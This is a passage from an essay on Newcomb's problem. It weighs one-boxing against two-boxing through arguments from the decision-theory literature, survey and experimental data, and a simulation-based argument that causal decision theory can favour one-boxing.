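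The essay's clearest statement of the charge is in a section that felipec labels as written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote that the problem begins to settle into a stable equilibrium once people treat the prediction, the agent and the choice as "parts of the same recursively coupled system". But the system has two stable outcomes, because forecast and choice agree whether the Predictor expects one-boxing and the person takes one box, or it expects two-boxing and she takes both. Everyone prefers the outcome worth $1,000,000 to the one worth $1,000, but stability does not favour either.

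Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue in *The philosopher's paradox* that two-boxers treat the choice as an isolated event, when it is the last stage of a process that began before the Predictor examined the person. In their view, a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions cohere over time, so the psychological make-up that produces her choice has already influenced the forecast. They conclude that she is wrong to treat the contents of the box as independent of what she does.

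Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks that both camps overlook something. In his view, the Predictor disguises a game that the person is playing against herself, because when she thinks about the forecast she is really thinking about her own decision, which she hasn't yet made. He expresses the hidden self-reference in two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
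- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose", which resembles the liar paradox, "I am lying". Slezak concludes that there is no right choice, and calls this the "no-box" view.

The contradiction depends on the statement about choosing the opposite, which describes someone who wants to defy the prediction, and neither one-boxers nor two-boxers want to do that. A two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the prediction, so a prediction of two-boxing creates no paradox.

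Slezak also denies that a common cause explains the Predictor's success. He argues that if the Predictor reads a brain state that comes before the decision, the person might still decide differently, and if it reads the decision itself, the reading comes too late to explain the forecast. But a forecaster that reads an earlier state can be right most of the time even if people sometimes decide differently. The demon in Slezak's own version of the problem is right 95% of the time, so his version allows for such mistakes.

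He suggests staging the problem with scalp electrodes, which can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. A computer would fill the box in that interval. Neal replies that less than half a second between forecast and choice is far too short for the deliberation Newcomb's problem requires.

### What two-boxers accept

Setting Slezak's paradox aside, the charge becomes an argument in four steps:

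1. Earlier states of a person cause her choice.
2. The Predictor reads those states, or signs of them.
3. The forecast and the choice are therefore correlated.
4. She should therefore choose as the correlation advises, and take one box.

Leading two-boxers accept that the agent is part of the system being predicted, but deny that she should therefore take only one box. Joyce is the most explicit about the causes involved. According to Neal, Joyce's 2018 list of conditions for a Newcomb problem has the Predictor examining the person's brain state, and Joyce explains how that person can still choose freely.

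Lewis recognized the correlation and deliberately left it out of his calculation. Neal quotes him insisting that expected utility must use the probability of each hypothesis about what causes what, not its probability given the act. Lewis would have had no reason to insist on this if he had thought the two probabilities were always equal.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published a classic defence of two-boxing in 1978, expected one-boxers to leave with more money. Viger and colleagues quote Gibbard and Harper's moral that someone who is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. According to *Critical Notice Sobel*, a review of Jordan Howard Sobel's work, Sobel, another two-boxer, described the chooser as nearly sure that the Predictor has already foreseen whatever he does.

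Joyce also has an explanation of why the choice feels difficult. In a 1999 book, he distinguished an act's *auspiciousness*, how good it would be to learn that you had done it, from its *efficacy*, how much good it would do. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes his view that people feel torn in Newcomb's problem because auspiciousness favors taking one box and efficacy favors taking both. A two-boxer can wish that she were about to refuse the extra $1,000, since that would be excellent news, and still take it.

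These writers know that the chooser is predictable, but they deny that a correlation should guide a choice when the choice has no influence on the thing it is correlated with. One-boxers can't answer by appealing to EDT, because doing so assumes what two-boxers deny. felipec complains that defending two-boxing by appealing to CDT is circular, and the same complaint applies to defending one-boxing by appealing to EDT.

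### Ice cream and sunscreen

felipec offers an analogy that doesn't begin from either theory. Imagine a study which finds that the more ice cream people have eaten in the past month, the more sunscreen reduces their risk of skin cancer. felipec asks whether people who have had plenty of ice cream lately should put on extra sunscreen. Someone might say no, because ice cream has no effect on sunscreen. But summer is a common cause. In summer people eat more ice cream and the sun is stronger, so the answer is yes. felipec concludes that two-boxers are equally wrong to ignore a correlation merely because they see no direct causal link.

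The advice about sunscreen is right, but CDT gives it too. Suppose Emmy has lost track of the seasons. Sunscreen is worth $10 to her in summer and $1 in winter, and it costs $6. If summer and winter are equally likely, it is worth $5.50 on average and she shouldn't buy it. Then she remembers eating a lot of ice cream, which makes summer 80% likely. The sunscreen is now worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = $8.20

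so she should buy it. The ice cream is evidence she already has, and the sunscreen is what she is deciding about. It really would protect her skin. Causal decision theorists have no objection to learning from correlations in this way before choosing the act with the best effects.

The story would resemble Newcomb's problem only if Emmy were deciding whether to eat the ice cream. Suppose she slightly dislikes ice cream but would love it to be summer. Eating it would not bring summer any closer, and if she ate it in the hope that it would, she would be making the same mistake as the man in Nozick's example who takes up baseball to avoid an inherited disease.

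One-boxers can fairly object to this revised story too. Most people eat ice cream because they are hot. Someone who eats it to have evidence of summer has a very unusual reason, so her eating it is weak evidence about the season. But the Predictor is accurate even about people who take one box because they want evidence of the million. The revised story therefore doesn't show that one-boxing is a mistake. The original story doesn't support one-boxing either, because it contains no correlation that two-boxers would ignore.

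### Choosing what you cannot cause

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, argues for one-boxing from an account of what choice is in a deterministic world. His 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* describes choosing as a kind of computation, in which an agent works out what would happen if it took each action and then takes the one with the best result. On this view, choosing is real even if its outcome is predetermined, just as adding up a list of numbers is real even though only one total is possible.

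Drescher then asks his audience to consider a property P that the universe might have had a billion years ago. The universe had P if and only if its state then, together with the laws of physics, implies that Drescher's right hand is up now. If he wants the universe to have had P, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so doesn't cause anything in the past, but he would be foolish to keep his hand down because the past is beyond his control. According to a review of *Good and Real*, Drescher's book calls this sort of connection between an act and an earlier state a "subjunctive means-end relation".

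He applies this to a Predictor that takes a detailed snapshot of the person and her surroundings and simulates what will happen. If she were to take one box, the snapshot would have shown a person who was going to take one box, and the million would be there. So she has a choice about whether the million is there, even though she can't cause or change it.

A two-boxer can accept the example of the raised hand and reject its extension to the money. Drescher defines P by what his hand does now, so the hand going up is all it takes for the universe to have had P. But the million is a pile of banknotes, and before the person chooses, a bystander could check whether it is there. Whether it *would* have been there if she had chosen differently depends on what stays the same in the imagined case. Drescher keeps the laws of physics and the Predictor's reliability fixed and lets the past vary, while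 Lewis keeps the past fixed and allows a small break in the laws. Drescher acknowledges that his arguments are intuitive and that he has no full theory of what would be true if an agent acted differently.

*Two-boxing is irrational* also starts from conditionals, but it uses ones a person would naturally accept before she chooses. She can reasonably think "if I were to one-box, I would get a million", and has no reason to think "if I were to one-box, I would get nothing". Viger and colleagues quote a similar point from the philosopher Michael Dummett. After taking one box, a person may correctly say that she would have been richer with both, but Dummett regarded this as a fact about how we use such sentences, not about what it is rational to do.

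That is a difficulty for Lewis, who said that two-boxers "are convinced by counterfactual conditionals", but it does not yet show that one-boxing is right. The person's reason for expecting a million if she one-boxes is that one-boxing would be a sign that the Predictor foresaw it. She needs a further reason to base her choice on a conditional she believes on those grounds.

Viger and colleagues look for that reason in the coherence of a rational person's life. They compare the choice to the end of a golf swing. The ball has already left the club when the golfer follows through, but instructors insist on the follow-through because nobody can hit the ball well while planning to stop short. They imagine an injured golfer who reasons that the ball has already been hit well or badly by then, so she may as well spare her shoulder, and who plays one bad shot after another as a result.

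The golfer's mistake has an ordinary causal explanation: before she hits the ball, she already intends to stop her swing after contact, and this intention spoils the stroke. A two-boxer would advise her to plan a full swing, and would likewise advise someone who has yet to meet the Predictor to become a one-boxer. The person in front of the boxes is more like a golfer who could pause with the ball already in the air, think for an hour about her shoulder, and should then stop if she could do so safely.

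Coherence doesn't clearly favour one-boxing. Viger and colleagues argue that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last moment would be acting against her psychological history, and so irrationally. By the same reasoning, a committed two-boxer would be irrational to leave the $1,000 behind. If rationality consists in following through, each of them should do what the Predictor already expects. Neal objects more generally that people sometimes reconsider a long-held view and reach a quite different conclusion.

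Viger and colleagues also describe a variation in which lifting the lid on the $1,000 nearly always opens a trap door under the million. They suspect that few two-boxers would touch the lid, and they are surely right. But in this version lifting the lid would cause the loss, so CDT forbids it. In the original problem, as they say, a player's final choice does not cause the million to be there.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

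One-boxers also argue more simply that they end up with more money. Viger and colleagues illustrate this with a game-show story, which Neal criticises. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single parent of three, says that most people who take one box win a million. She takes one box and wins. Philosophy students in the audience scoff at her for giving up $1,000. The second contestant, one of their fellow students, takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves with $1,000, muttering that she would have had nothing if she had taken only the opaque box.

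The student was right about that, and she could have worked it out beforehand from Cassandra's only question, whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. Neal suggests that Viger and colleagues missed this because they wanted to mock two-boxers.

He tries to repair the story by making the student a former military intelligence officer who has just started her course and whose classmates keep quiet. She then doesn't know how philosophy students tend to choose, so her own choice can be evidence of it. But the repair works only if she considers herself typical. She may think that her background makes her untypical, and that Cassandra's record with other philosophy students is therefore weak evidence about her.

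Arif Ahmed and Huw Price make the argument without the story in a 2012 paper that Neal quotes. They argue that the act EDT recommends has a higher average return than the act CDT recommends. If the Predictor is right 95% of the time, as they assume, one-boxers average $950,000 and two-boxers $51,000. Anyone can calculate these figures before playing, and causal decision theorists accept them. Causal decision theorists therefore recommend two-boxing to people whose only aim is to win as much as possible, even though they can foresee that much smaller winnings will follow.

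The difference also results from the Predictor's skill. Viger and colleagues agree that two-boxing would be rational if the Predictor had just been lucky, because past luck would be no evidence about the next player. A skilled Predictor, however, will keep producing the same averages.

Two-boxers reply that the two groups faced different boxes. Take 1,000 players, half of whom choose each way:

| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
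|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 475 people, $1,000,000 each | 25 people, $0 each |
| Two-boxers | 25 people, $1,001,000 each | 475 people, $1,000 each |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers when the box is full, and also when it is empty. One-boxers are richer overall only because many more of them had a full box. Lewis complained that two-boxers "were never given any choice about whether to have a million". Joyce held that even a one-boxer who walks away with a fortune has made an irrational choice that cost her $1,000.

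The same pattern appears in ordinary statistics. A hospital that treats the most serious cases may have a higher death rate than its neighbour and yet be better for every kind of patient. A sensible patient compares how the two hospitals do with people as ill as she is, because her choice of hospital doesn't change how ill she already is. Two-boxers likewise hold the contents of the box fixed when they compare their options, because their choice doesn't change what is already in it.

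A one-boxer can answer that the patient usually knows how ill she is, while the player doesn't know which column of the table she is in, and her choice is the best evidence she will get. But if one hospital is better for both mild and serious cases, the patient should go there even if she doesn't know how ill she is. The two sides therefore can't use the table to settle their dispute until they agree whether to group players by what they chose or by what the boxes contained, and they disagree about that for the same reason they disagree about whether to take one box or both.

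Suppose the player falls ill after the forecast and a friend whom nobody has examined takes her place. Viger and colleagues concede that the friend should take both boxes and hope that the player was a firm one-boxer. The friend's choice carries no information about the contents, so the average returns now also favour two-boxing. Yet the closed box is the same, and neither the player nor her friend can affect what is in it. A two-boxer therefore sees no reason for them to act differently, while a one-boxer thinks that the difference in evidence is reason enough.

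Neal points out that the average-return argument works just as well when the Predictor is 51% accurate, which is awkward for one-boxers who find it convincing only when the Predictor is very accurate.

Gibbard and Harper's remark about rewarding irrationality suggests a further reply, that the game is unfair. Drescher compares this to complaining about an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. He finds the complaint suspect because the person facing the boxes, unlike the student, knows about the rigging and can take it into account. But a student who knew about the rigging would give wrong answers because they would earn her marks, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor has already filled the boxes by the time the person chooses.

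An online commenter on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* says that it would be unfair to punish people for following CDT whatever they chose, but that Newcomb's problem rewards anyone who takes one box, even someone who picks the first option in alphabetical order. This refutes the idea that the Predictor is prejudiced against a theory. Two-boxers can still point out that the Predictor pays for the choice it expects, not the choice itself, so 25 of the 500 one-boxers in the table get nothing.

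### What surveys and experiments have found

Whether ordinary two-boxers overlook their own predictability is a question about psychology, and arguments from the published work of Lewis or Joyce can't answer it. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* collects figures from the first PhilPapers survey of philosophers, carried out in 2009, and from a 2012 survey of readers of Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality where most posts on the subject had favoured one-boxing:

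| Group | Number of people | One box | Two boxes | Undecided or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 65.4% |
| Philosophy faculty | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Decision theory specialists | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 12.9% |
| Less Wrong readers | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 32.0% |

Two-boxing is more common among people who study the problem professionally, the opposite of what one would expect if it came from missing something simple. This could be because training persuades people, or because those who find one-boxing obvious lose interest in the subject. The sample was also small, with only 31 specialists.

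The survey also offers some indirect evidence that two-boxers do not see their choices as independent of earlier causes. Specialists in decision theory were more likely than other philosophers to be compatibilists, and two-boxers were more likely to be atheists and to think that consciousness is physical. The link with atheism was weak, however, with a correlation of 0.125 across 655 pairs of answers.

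Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, measured the link more directly. They ran four studies with 1,305 people, most of whom played for real money. One box held $1 and the second held $3 or nothing. They falsely told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice, and told others that a random device had filled the second box.

In the first study, 41% of people took one box when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed the device was random. In the second, which had 601 participants, 42% to 45% took one box with the AI and 15.3% did without it. The effect also occurs with human predictors. When Naito and Shirado described everyday situations such as a job interview, people made the equivalent of the one-boxing choice 26.7% of the time with an AI predictor, 36.6% with a human expert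 and 10.6% with no predictor.

People's beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with what they chose. This counts against felipec, who expects believers in free will to take both boxes, and against *Contingent Free Choice* (2019), in which the solution to Newcomb's problem depends entirely on which of two definitions of free choice one adopts. But the analysis was exploratory, as Naito and Shirado had not designed the studies to test this. They did find that people who knew more about AI or were more willing to take risks were more likely to one-box.

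Their second study also asked people how often the AI would match their choice in 100 plays. The average answer was about 62, and was similar for one-boxers and two-boxers. So the two-boxers took both boxes even though they thought the AI could predict them better than chance.

The one-boxers are harder to explain. With prizes of $1 and $3, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the Predictor's accuracy is above two thirds. At 62%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 on average and two-boxing $2.14. Some people will have put the accuracy higher than 62%, but many one-boxers probably weren't following EDT's calculation. Neither theory gave people a reason to take only one box when they faced a random device.

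### Do one-boxers believe they can influence the past?

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky drew the opposite conclusion from felipec's and thought that one-boxers were confused. Their experiment used a made-up prediction program, with 20 points in one box and either 250 or nothing in the other. Participants heard that 92% of people who had taken only the second box had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who had taken both. On those figures, one-boxing is worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5.

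Shafir and Tversky thought the 65% who took one box had failed to think through each possibility in turn. They explained their prisoner's dilemma results the same way, in which some people cooperated only while they didn't know what the other player had done. They called this "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, without really believing that they can.

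The experiment can't establish that diagnosis, because a participant who followed EDT would have made the same choice. Another weakness, Neal notes, is that people had little time to think. Ahmed suggests that the participants may have thought the program detected only their initial inclinations. The tickle defence would then apply, so EDT would have recommended taking both boxes too. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this about the program.

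Later evidence gives Shafir and Tversky some support. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews earlier figures and finds that one-boxing was most common where people could most easily imagine that their choice affected the forecast. In a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Larson, 17 of 19 people took one box, but it was unclear whether they understood that their choice could not affect the forecast. Of 652 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with their choices, 74% said they would take one box.

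The same paper reports two new studies of people without philosophical training. Most took one box in the first study, and most took both in the second, which did more to rule out backward causation. The paper attributes this to people becoming more likely to two-box as it becomes clearer that the choice can't affect the past. If so, many ordinary one-boxers either don't treat themselves as part of one causal system or imagine a system in which causes can run backwards. But the studies also differed in other ways, so the explanation is tentative.

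Another result from the paper gives the charge more support. If you had played but forgotten your choice, Joyce would expect you to hope that you had taken one box, because you would then almost certainly be rich. Ordinary two-boxers did not distinguish what they would choose from what they would like to learn they had chosen. Perhaps they hadn't noticed what their choice implied about the forecast, but they may also have wanted to give consistent answers, or thought both questions asked which choice was better. Joyce's distinction explains how a philosopher can take both boxes while knowing what that implies about the forecast, but it doesn't seem to describe how most two-boxers think.

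No study has tested this charge. To test it directly, researchers could first check whether people understand that the same earlier states lead to both the forecast and the choice. They could then explain this to a random half of the two-boxers, without suggesting that their choice could affect the past, and see whether more of them change their minds than in the other half. felipec predicts that people who would ignore the correlation between ice cream and sunscreen will also take both boxes, which would be even easier to check.

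## If the forecast comes from a simulation, could you be the simulation?

Two-boxers rely on the fact that the Predictor has already filled the boxes when the person chooses. If the Predictor forecasts her choice by simulating her, she may not know whether it has filled them yet. The simulated person also believes she is standing in front of two boxes, and the Predictor fills the real ones only after seeing what she does. Someone who can't tell whether she is real or simulated may therefore have an ordinary causal reason to take one box.

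This argument leaves CDT unchanged. It concerns *self-locating uncertainty*, which means not knowing which of several similar observers in the world you are.

### Why a very good Predictor might have to copy you

In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By this definition, a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. Aaronson imagines someone in front of the boxes who remembers a counsellor scolding him for hiding candy bars at summer camp. This person counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd.

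To foresee this, the Predictor would have to know about the memory and that it would surface. Since any memory might affect the choice, Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can predict this choice can predict everything else about you. The Predictor must then be running a copy of you. You can't prove that you are the original by pinching yourself, because the copy does the same.

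Neal had the idea independently and wrote a paper on it in the 1980s. The journal *Mind* rejected it, and he published a short version in 2006. His 2026 paper explains in more detail why a nearly perfect Predictor would need a simulation. Forecasting from categories of people gets harder as the Predictor takes account of more details of a person's brain, because fewer people are similar enough to learn from. The person's choice might also depend on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that an accuracy such as 0.9999 would require the Predictor to simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room she is in.

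Neal doubts that anyone could simulate the participant perfectly. According to quantum physics, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. A simulation might still work if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, but we don't know whether it does. Neal suspects that a conscious simulation very like the participant is possible in principle, but that for some people it would quite often choose differently from the real person.

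### What CDT recommends

Suppose the Predictor runs one simulation of Emmy and puts in the million if the simulated Emmy takes one box. The real Emmy's winnings then depend on both choices:

| | Emmy is real, and the simulation took one box | Emmy is real, and the simulation took both | Emmy is the simulation, and the real Emmy will take one box | Emmy is the simulation, and the real Emmy will take both |
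|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is worse in the last two columns. Let q be Emmy's probability that she is the simulation. One-boxing has the better expected effects if

q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000

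which is true when q is greater than 1/1001. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000, or $499,500.

EDT also recommends one-boxing, by a margin that Neal calculates as $999,000 × R, where R is the Predictor's accuracy. CDT's margin is $499,500 whatever R is, because CDT counts only the effects of Emmy's own choice. EDT also counts what her choice suggests about the other Emmy's choice, so its margin is about twice CDT's when R is close to 1.

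Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise taking both. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, replies that if Emmy is the simulation, her friend may not really be there. If the Predictor has simulated the friend too, and the friend understands the situation, the friend will advise taking one box.

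None of this requires backward causation, although some readers of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that makes the same argument, thought it did. The Predictor scans Emmy, simulates her, and fills the boxes based on what the simulated Emmy does, and then the real Emmy chooses. One commenter compared her to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. An agent can still use CDT when she is uncertain in this sense about who she is.

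Lewis came close to this argument. In a 1979 paper that Neal quotes, he called simulation the best way to predict a choice, and suggested making an atom-for-atom replica of himself and seeing whether it took the $1,000. He did not ask how he would know that he wasn't the replica. In this case a leading two-boxer does seem to have overlooked something about his place in the system, though it gives him a reason to one-box that already counts under his own theory.

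### Why would a simulation care?

The simulated Emmy gets no money, and the Predictor will presumably shut her down once she has chosen. The calculation assumes that she still wants the real Emmy to be rich. Aaronson makes this assumption when answering a reader, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that it may be a weak point.

If she doesn't care, her choice matters to her only if she is real, so she should choose as though she were. CDT then recommends two-boxing and EDT recommends one-boxing, as in the original problem.

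She doesn't need to care much, however. Suppose that, if she is the simulation, each dollar the real Emmy receives is worth c dollars to her. One-boxing is then better if

c × q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000

When q is 1/2, c needs to be only slightly more than 0.001, so even someone who values the other Emmy's dollar at a fifth of a cent should take one box.

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her not to care at all about someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to hers, especially since she may be that person. Neal also doubts that such indifference is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about herself exactly as she is now would have no reason to care about her own future.

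That last argument is not decisive, because Emmy's future self will remember what she is thinking now, but the real Emmy will never remember anything from the simulation. Neal's own conditions for Newcomb's problem also require that participants not care what other participants receive, so the simulated Emmy must count the real one as herself to care what she receives. Neal suggests a way around this in his 2006 paper. Emmy may always have intended to give the money to charity, in which case she wants the charity to have the million whether she is real or simulated.

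### How likely is she to be the simulation?

If Emmy knows that the Predictor runs exactly one simulation, and nothing she observes helps her tell whether she is the simulation or the real participant, a natural value for q is 1/2. With n simulations and one real participant, the same reasoning gives n/(n + 1). The answer is less clear when she doesn't know how many simulations there are.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a Predictor that tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the Predictor simulates the agent, Emmy, and forecasts whatever the simulation does. If it lands heads, the Predictor decides at random whether to put in the million. The Predictor is therefore right 75% of the time. There is one Emmy if the coin lands heads and two, the original and the simulation, if it lands tails.

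This has the same structure as the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday and toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they make her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She doesn't know which day it is when she wakes. *Halfers* think she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing. *Thirders* think it should be 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her awakenings would be in runs where the coin landed heads.

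Neal is a thirder, partly because of a bet. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet in which she wins $2 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If she thinks the probability of heads is 1/2, the bet seems to lose her 50 cents on average, so she will refuse it. Yet accepting it every time would win her $4 after tails and lose her $3 after heads, an average gain of 50 cents per experiment.

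One argument for thirding also has an awkward consequence. It assumes that your own existence is evidence that there are many observers. Suppose one theory says there are ten trillion intelligent species in the universe, and an equally plausible theory says there are ten. On this assumption, you should consider the first theory a trillion times more likely before doing any experiments. Neal reaches 1/3 without the assumption, by conditioning on the fact that someone exists with all of Beauty's memories, down to the smallest detail. He argues that the example supports no clear conclusion when the two theories also differ about the size of the universe.

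For Emmy, let h be the probability that the Predictor runs a simulation, and suppose that it otherwise fills the box at random. A halfer's q is h/2 and a thirder's is h/(1 + h). The rules disagree about q whenever h is between 0 and 1, but they rarely disagree about what she should do:

| h | Halfer's q | Thirder's q | CDT's gain from one-boxing for a halfer | CDT's gain from one-boxing for a thirder |
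|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $499,500 | $499,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | $249,250 | $332,667 |
| 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 | −$249 | $499 |

The two rules give different advice only when h is between about 0.001 and 0.002. If Emmy could commit before the Predictor examined her, she would commit to one-boxing whenever h was above 0.001. Thirding and EDT have the same threshold. The Predictor's accuracy is 0.5 + h/2, which is 0.5005 when h is 0.001.

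Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a more general result in 1997. If the world depends on an agent's policy only through exact copies of her, CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that looks best in advance.

The last row of the table also shows that CDT can recommend one-boxing to a participant who only slightly suspects that the Predictor uses simulations, a case Neal sets aside. If Emmy has no idea how the Predictor works, thinks there is a 1% chance that it is running a conscious simulation of her, and cares about the real Emmy's winnings, CDT recommends one-boxing under either rule. It recommends taking both boxes only if she is more than 99.8% sure that the Predictor isn't running such a simulation, or more than 99.9% sure if she is a thirder.

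### Several unreliable simulations

A Predictor that can't copy Emmy exactly might run several simulations, each with slightly different random details, and predict the choice most of them make. Neal works through a case with three simulations whose choices can differ only because each Emmy deliberately randomises.

Suppose all four Emmys take one box with probability p. The chance that at least two of the three simulations do so is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The real Emmy's expected winnings are therefore

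1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p)

Her expected winnings are highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which gives a p of about 0.99983, so she should take both boxes about one time in 6,000. Her expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if she always took one box.

Eight cents is a tiny gain, but CDT will not support one-boxing every time. A simulated Emmy's choice makes a difference only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). She has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation and a 1/4 chance of being real, so CDT's gain from one-boxing is

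(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000

For different values of p, this comes to:

| Probability that each of the other Emmys takes one box | CDT's gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$250 |
| 0.01 | $14,600 |
| 0.5 | $374,750 |
| 0.99 | $14,600 |
| 0.99983 | about $0 |
| 1 | −$250 |

If Emmy is certain that the others will take one box, her own choice can't change the majority, so she may as well take the extra $1,000 in case she is real. At p = 0.99983 she is indifferent, and has no reason to regret either result of randomising. Neal adds that this point is stable, because CDT would favour two-boxing if she raised p slightly and one-boxing if she lowered it. Neal also concludes that the real and simulated Emmys can't be a single person who necessarily makes one choice, since randomising helps only if they can choose differently.

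The first row creates a problem that Neal doesn't discuss. If Emmy is certain that the others will take both boxes, then according to CDT she should do the same, and the real Emmy leaves with only $1,000. Always two-boxing is therefore *ratifiable*, meaning that an agent who expects to follow this policy has no reason to depart from it. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best policy is ratifiable, but worse ones may be too. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three ratifiable policies, including the worst one available.

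In Neal's case, Emmy needs only a little doubt to avoid this trap. One-boxing becomes better once she thinks each of the others has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking one box. If the simulations are so unreliable that the Predictor needs three of them, she would probably have that much doubt.

### Is the simulation conscious?

Neal's argument assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of Emmy is conscious. If functionalism is false, the simulation may be a *zombie*, which behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. In that case Emmy, who knows that she is conscious, could conclude that she is the real participant. Neal thinks she should then take both boxes, as she should when the Predictor uses categories.

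The zombie would go through the same steps and take both boxes too, leaving the real box empty. A one-boxer might raise this as an objection, but it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to one-box, because if Emmy is conscious and the simulation isn't, the Predictor has already filled the boxes.

The zombie objection works only if Emmy is almost certain that functionalism is false. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulation is conscious, she is in the same position as someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the Predictor runs a conscious simulation. A thirder would then calculate q as 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048, which is far above 1/1001.

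Conscious beings are harder to count if the participant is a computer program. A Predictor could copy the program perfectly and run the copy in an identical artificial environment. Neal asks whether this would create a second conscious being, and notes that some computers already perform every operation twice to catch errors. He leaves the question open and treats it as separate from the standard problem, which is about humans.

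### Predictors that do not simulate

A reader of Aaronson's post objected that the Predictor only has to forecast one choice, so simulating a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson replied that you could base your choice on any memory or feeling. Another reader answered that people have limited mental powers and can't base a choice on just anything.

The readers are right about most people, whom a crude method can predict fairly well. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson describes a simple program he wrote to guess whether someone would next type "f" or "d". It was right 70% to 80% of the time, and he couldn't beat it even though he knew how it worked. But it was right only half the time about one student, who said he "just used his free will". Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy for everyone requires more than a crude method, because such a method can fail with particular people.

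The first reader also pointed out that Aaronson's solution could be self-defeating if it became famous. A Predictor could check whether someone knew and accepted the solution and, if so, forecast one-boxing without simulating them. The million would then already be in the box, so people who accepted the solution would do better to take both boxes.

In 2006, Neal argued that anyone who thinks another method is possible should give at least a hint of how a Predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. The request is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no such method exists. The argument also doesn't apply at lower accuracies. Aaronson told his students that a Predictor that is right 90% of the time still creates a paradox. Such a Predictor might not need to copy anyone.

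Cooper and colleagues consider extending the argument to Predictors that run no simulation. They suggest that whether you identify with something should perhaps depend only on how it behaves. If the Predictor's forecast always matches what Emmy does, she might treat the forecast as another copy of herself. For less accurate forecasts, they propose that the more a part of the world changes its behaviour when her policy changes slightly, the more credence she should give to being that part. They prove that, with this rule, CDT always permits the policy that looks best in advance, provided that each part's behaviour depends smoothly on her policy and the parts randomise independently.

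They prove that, without smoothness, no reasonable rule can always do this. They call a rule reasonable if it gives some credence to being any exact copy of the agent that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not arise.

The mathematics is sound, but the extension loses much of what made the original argument persuasive. Emmy could wonder whether she was the simulation because the simulation would be having the same thoughts. A table of people's heights and brain volumes has no thoughts, so she doesn't have that reason to wonder whether she is part of it. The rule can also produce many different sets of beliefs for the same problem, all of which permit the same policies. It looks more like a way to make CDT agree with planning in advance than an account of what she has evidence for.

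### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

If Emmy may be the simulation, she doesn't know that the Predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal accepts that his scenario may therefore break his own condition that participants know how the game is set up.

The Predictor couldn't restore the condition by assuring Emmy that she is real. An accurate simulation would have to receive the same assurance, so she would learn nothing from it. She might also worry that there is no real participant and no money. Neal sets this possibility aside. It wouldn't change the recommendation, because neither choice would then earn anyone anything.

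A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated person would find when she opened the box. Another reader suggested that the Predictor could end the simulation as soon as it knew her choice. Until then, she could see the same things as the real participant.

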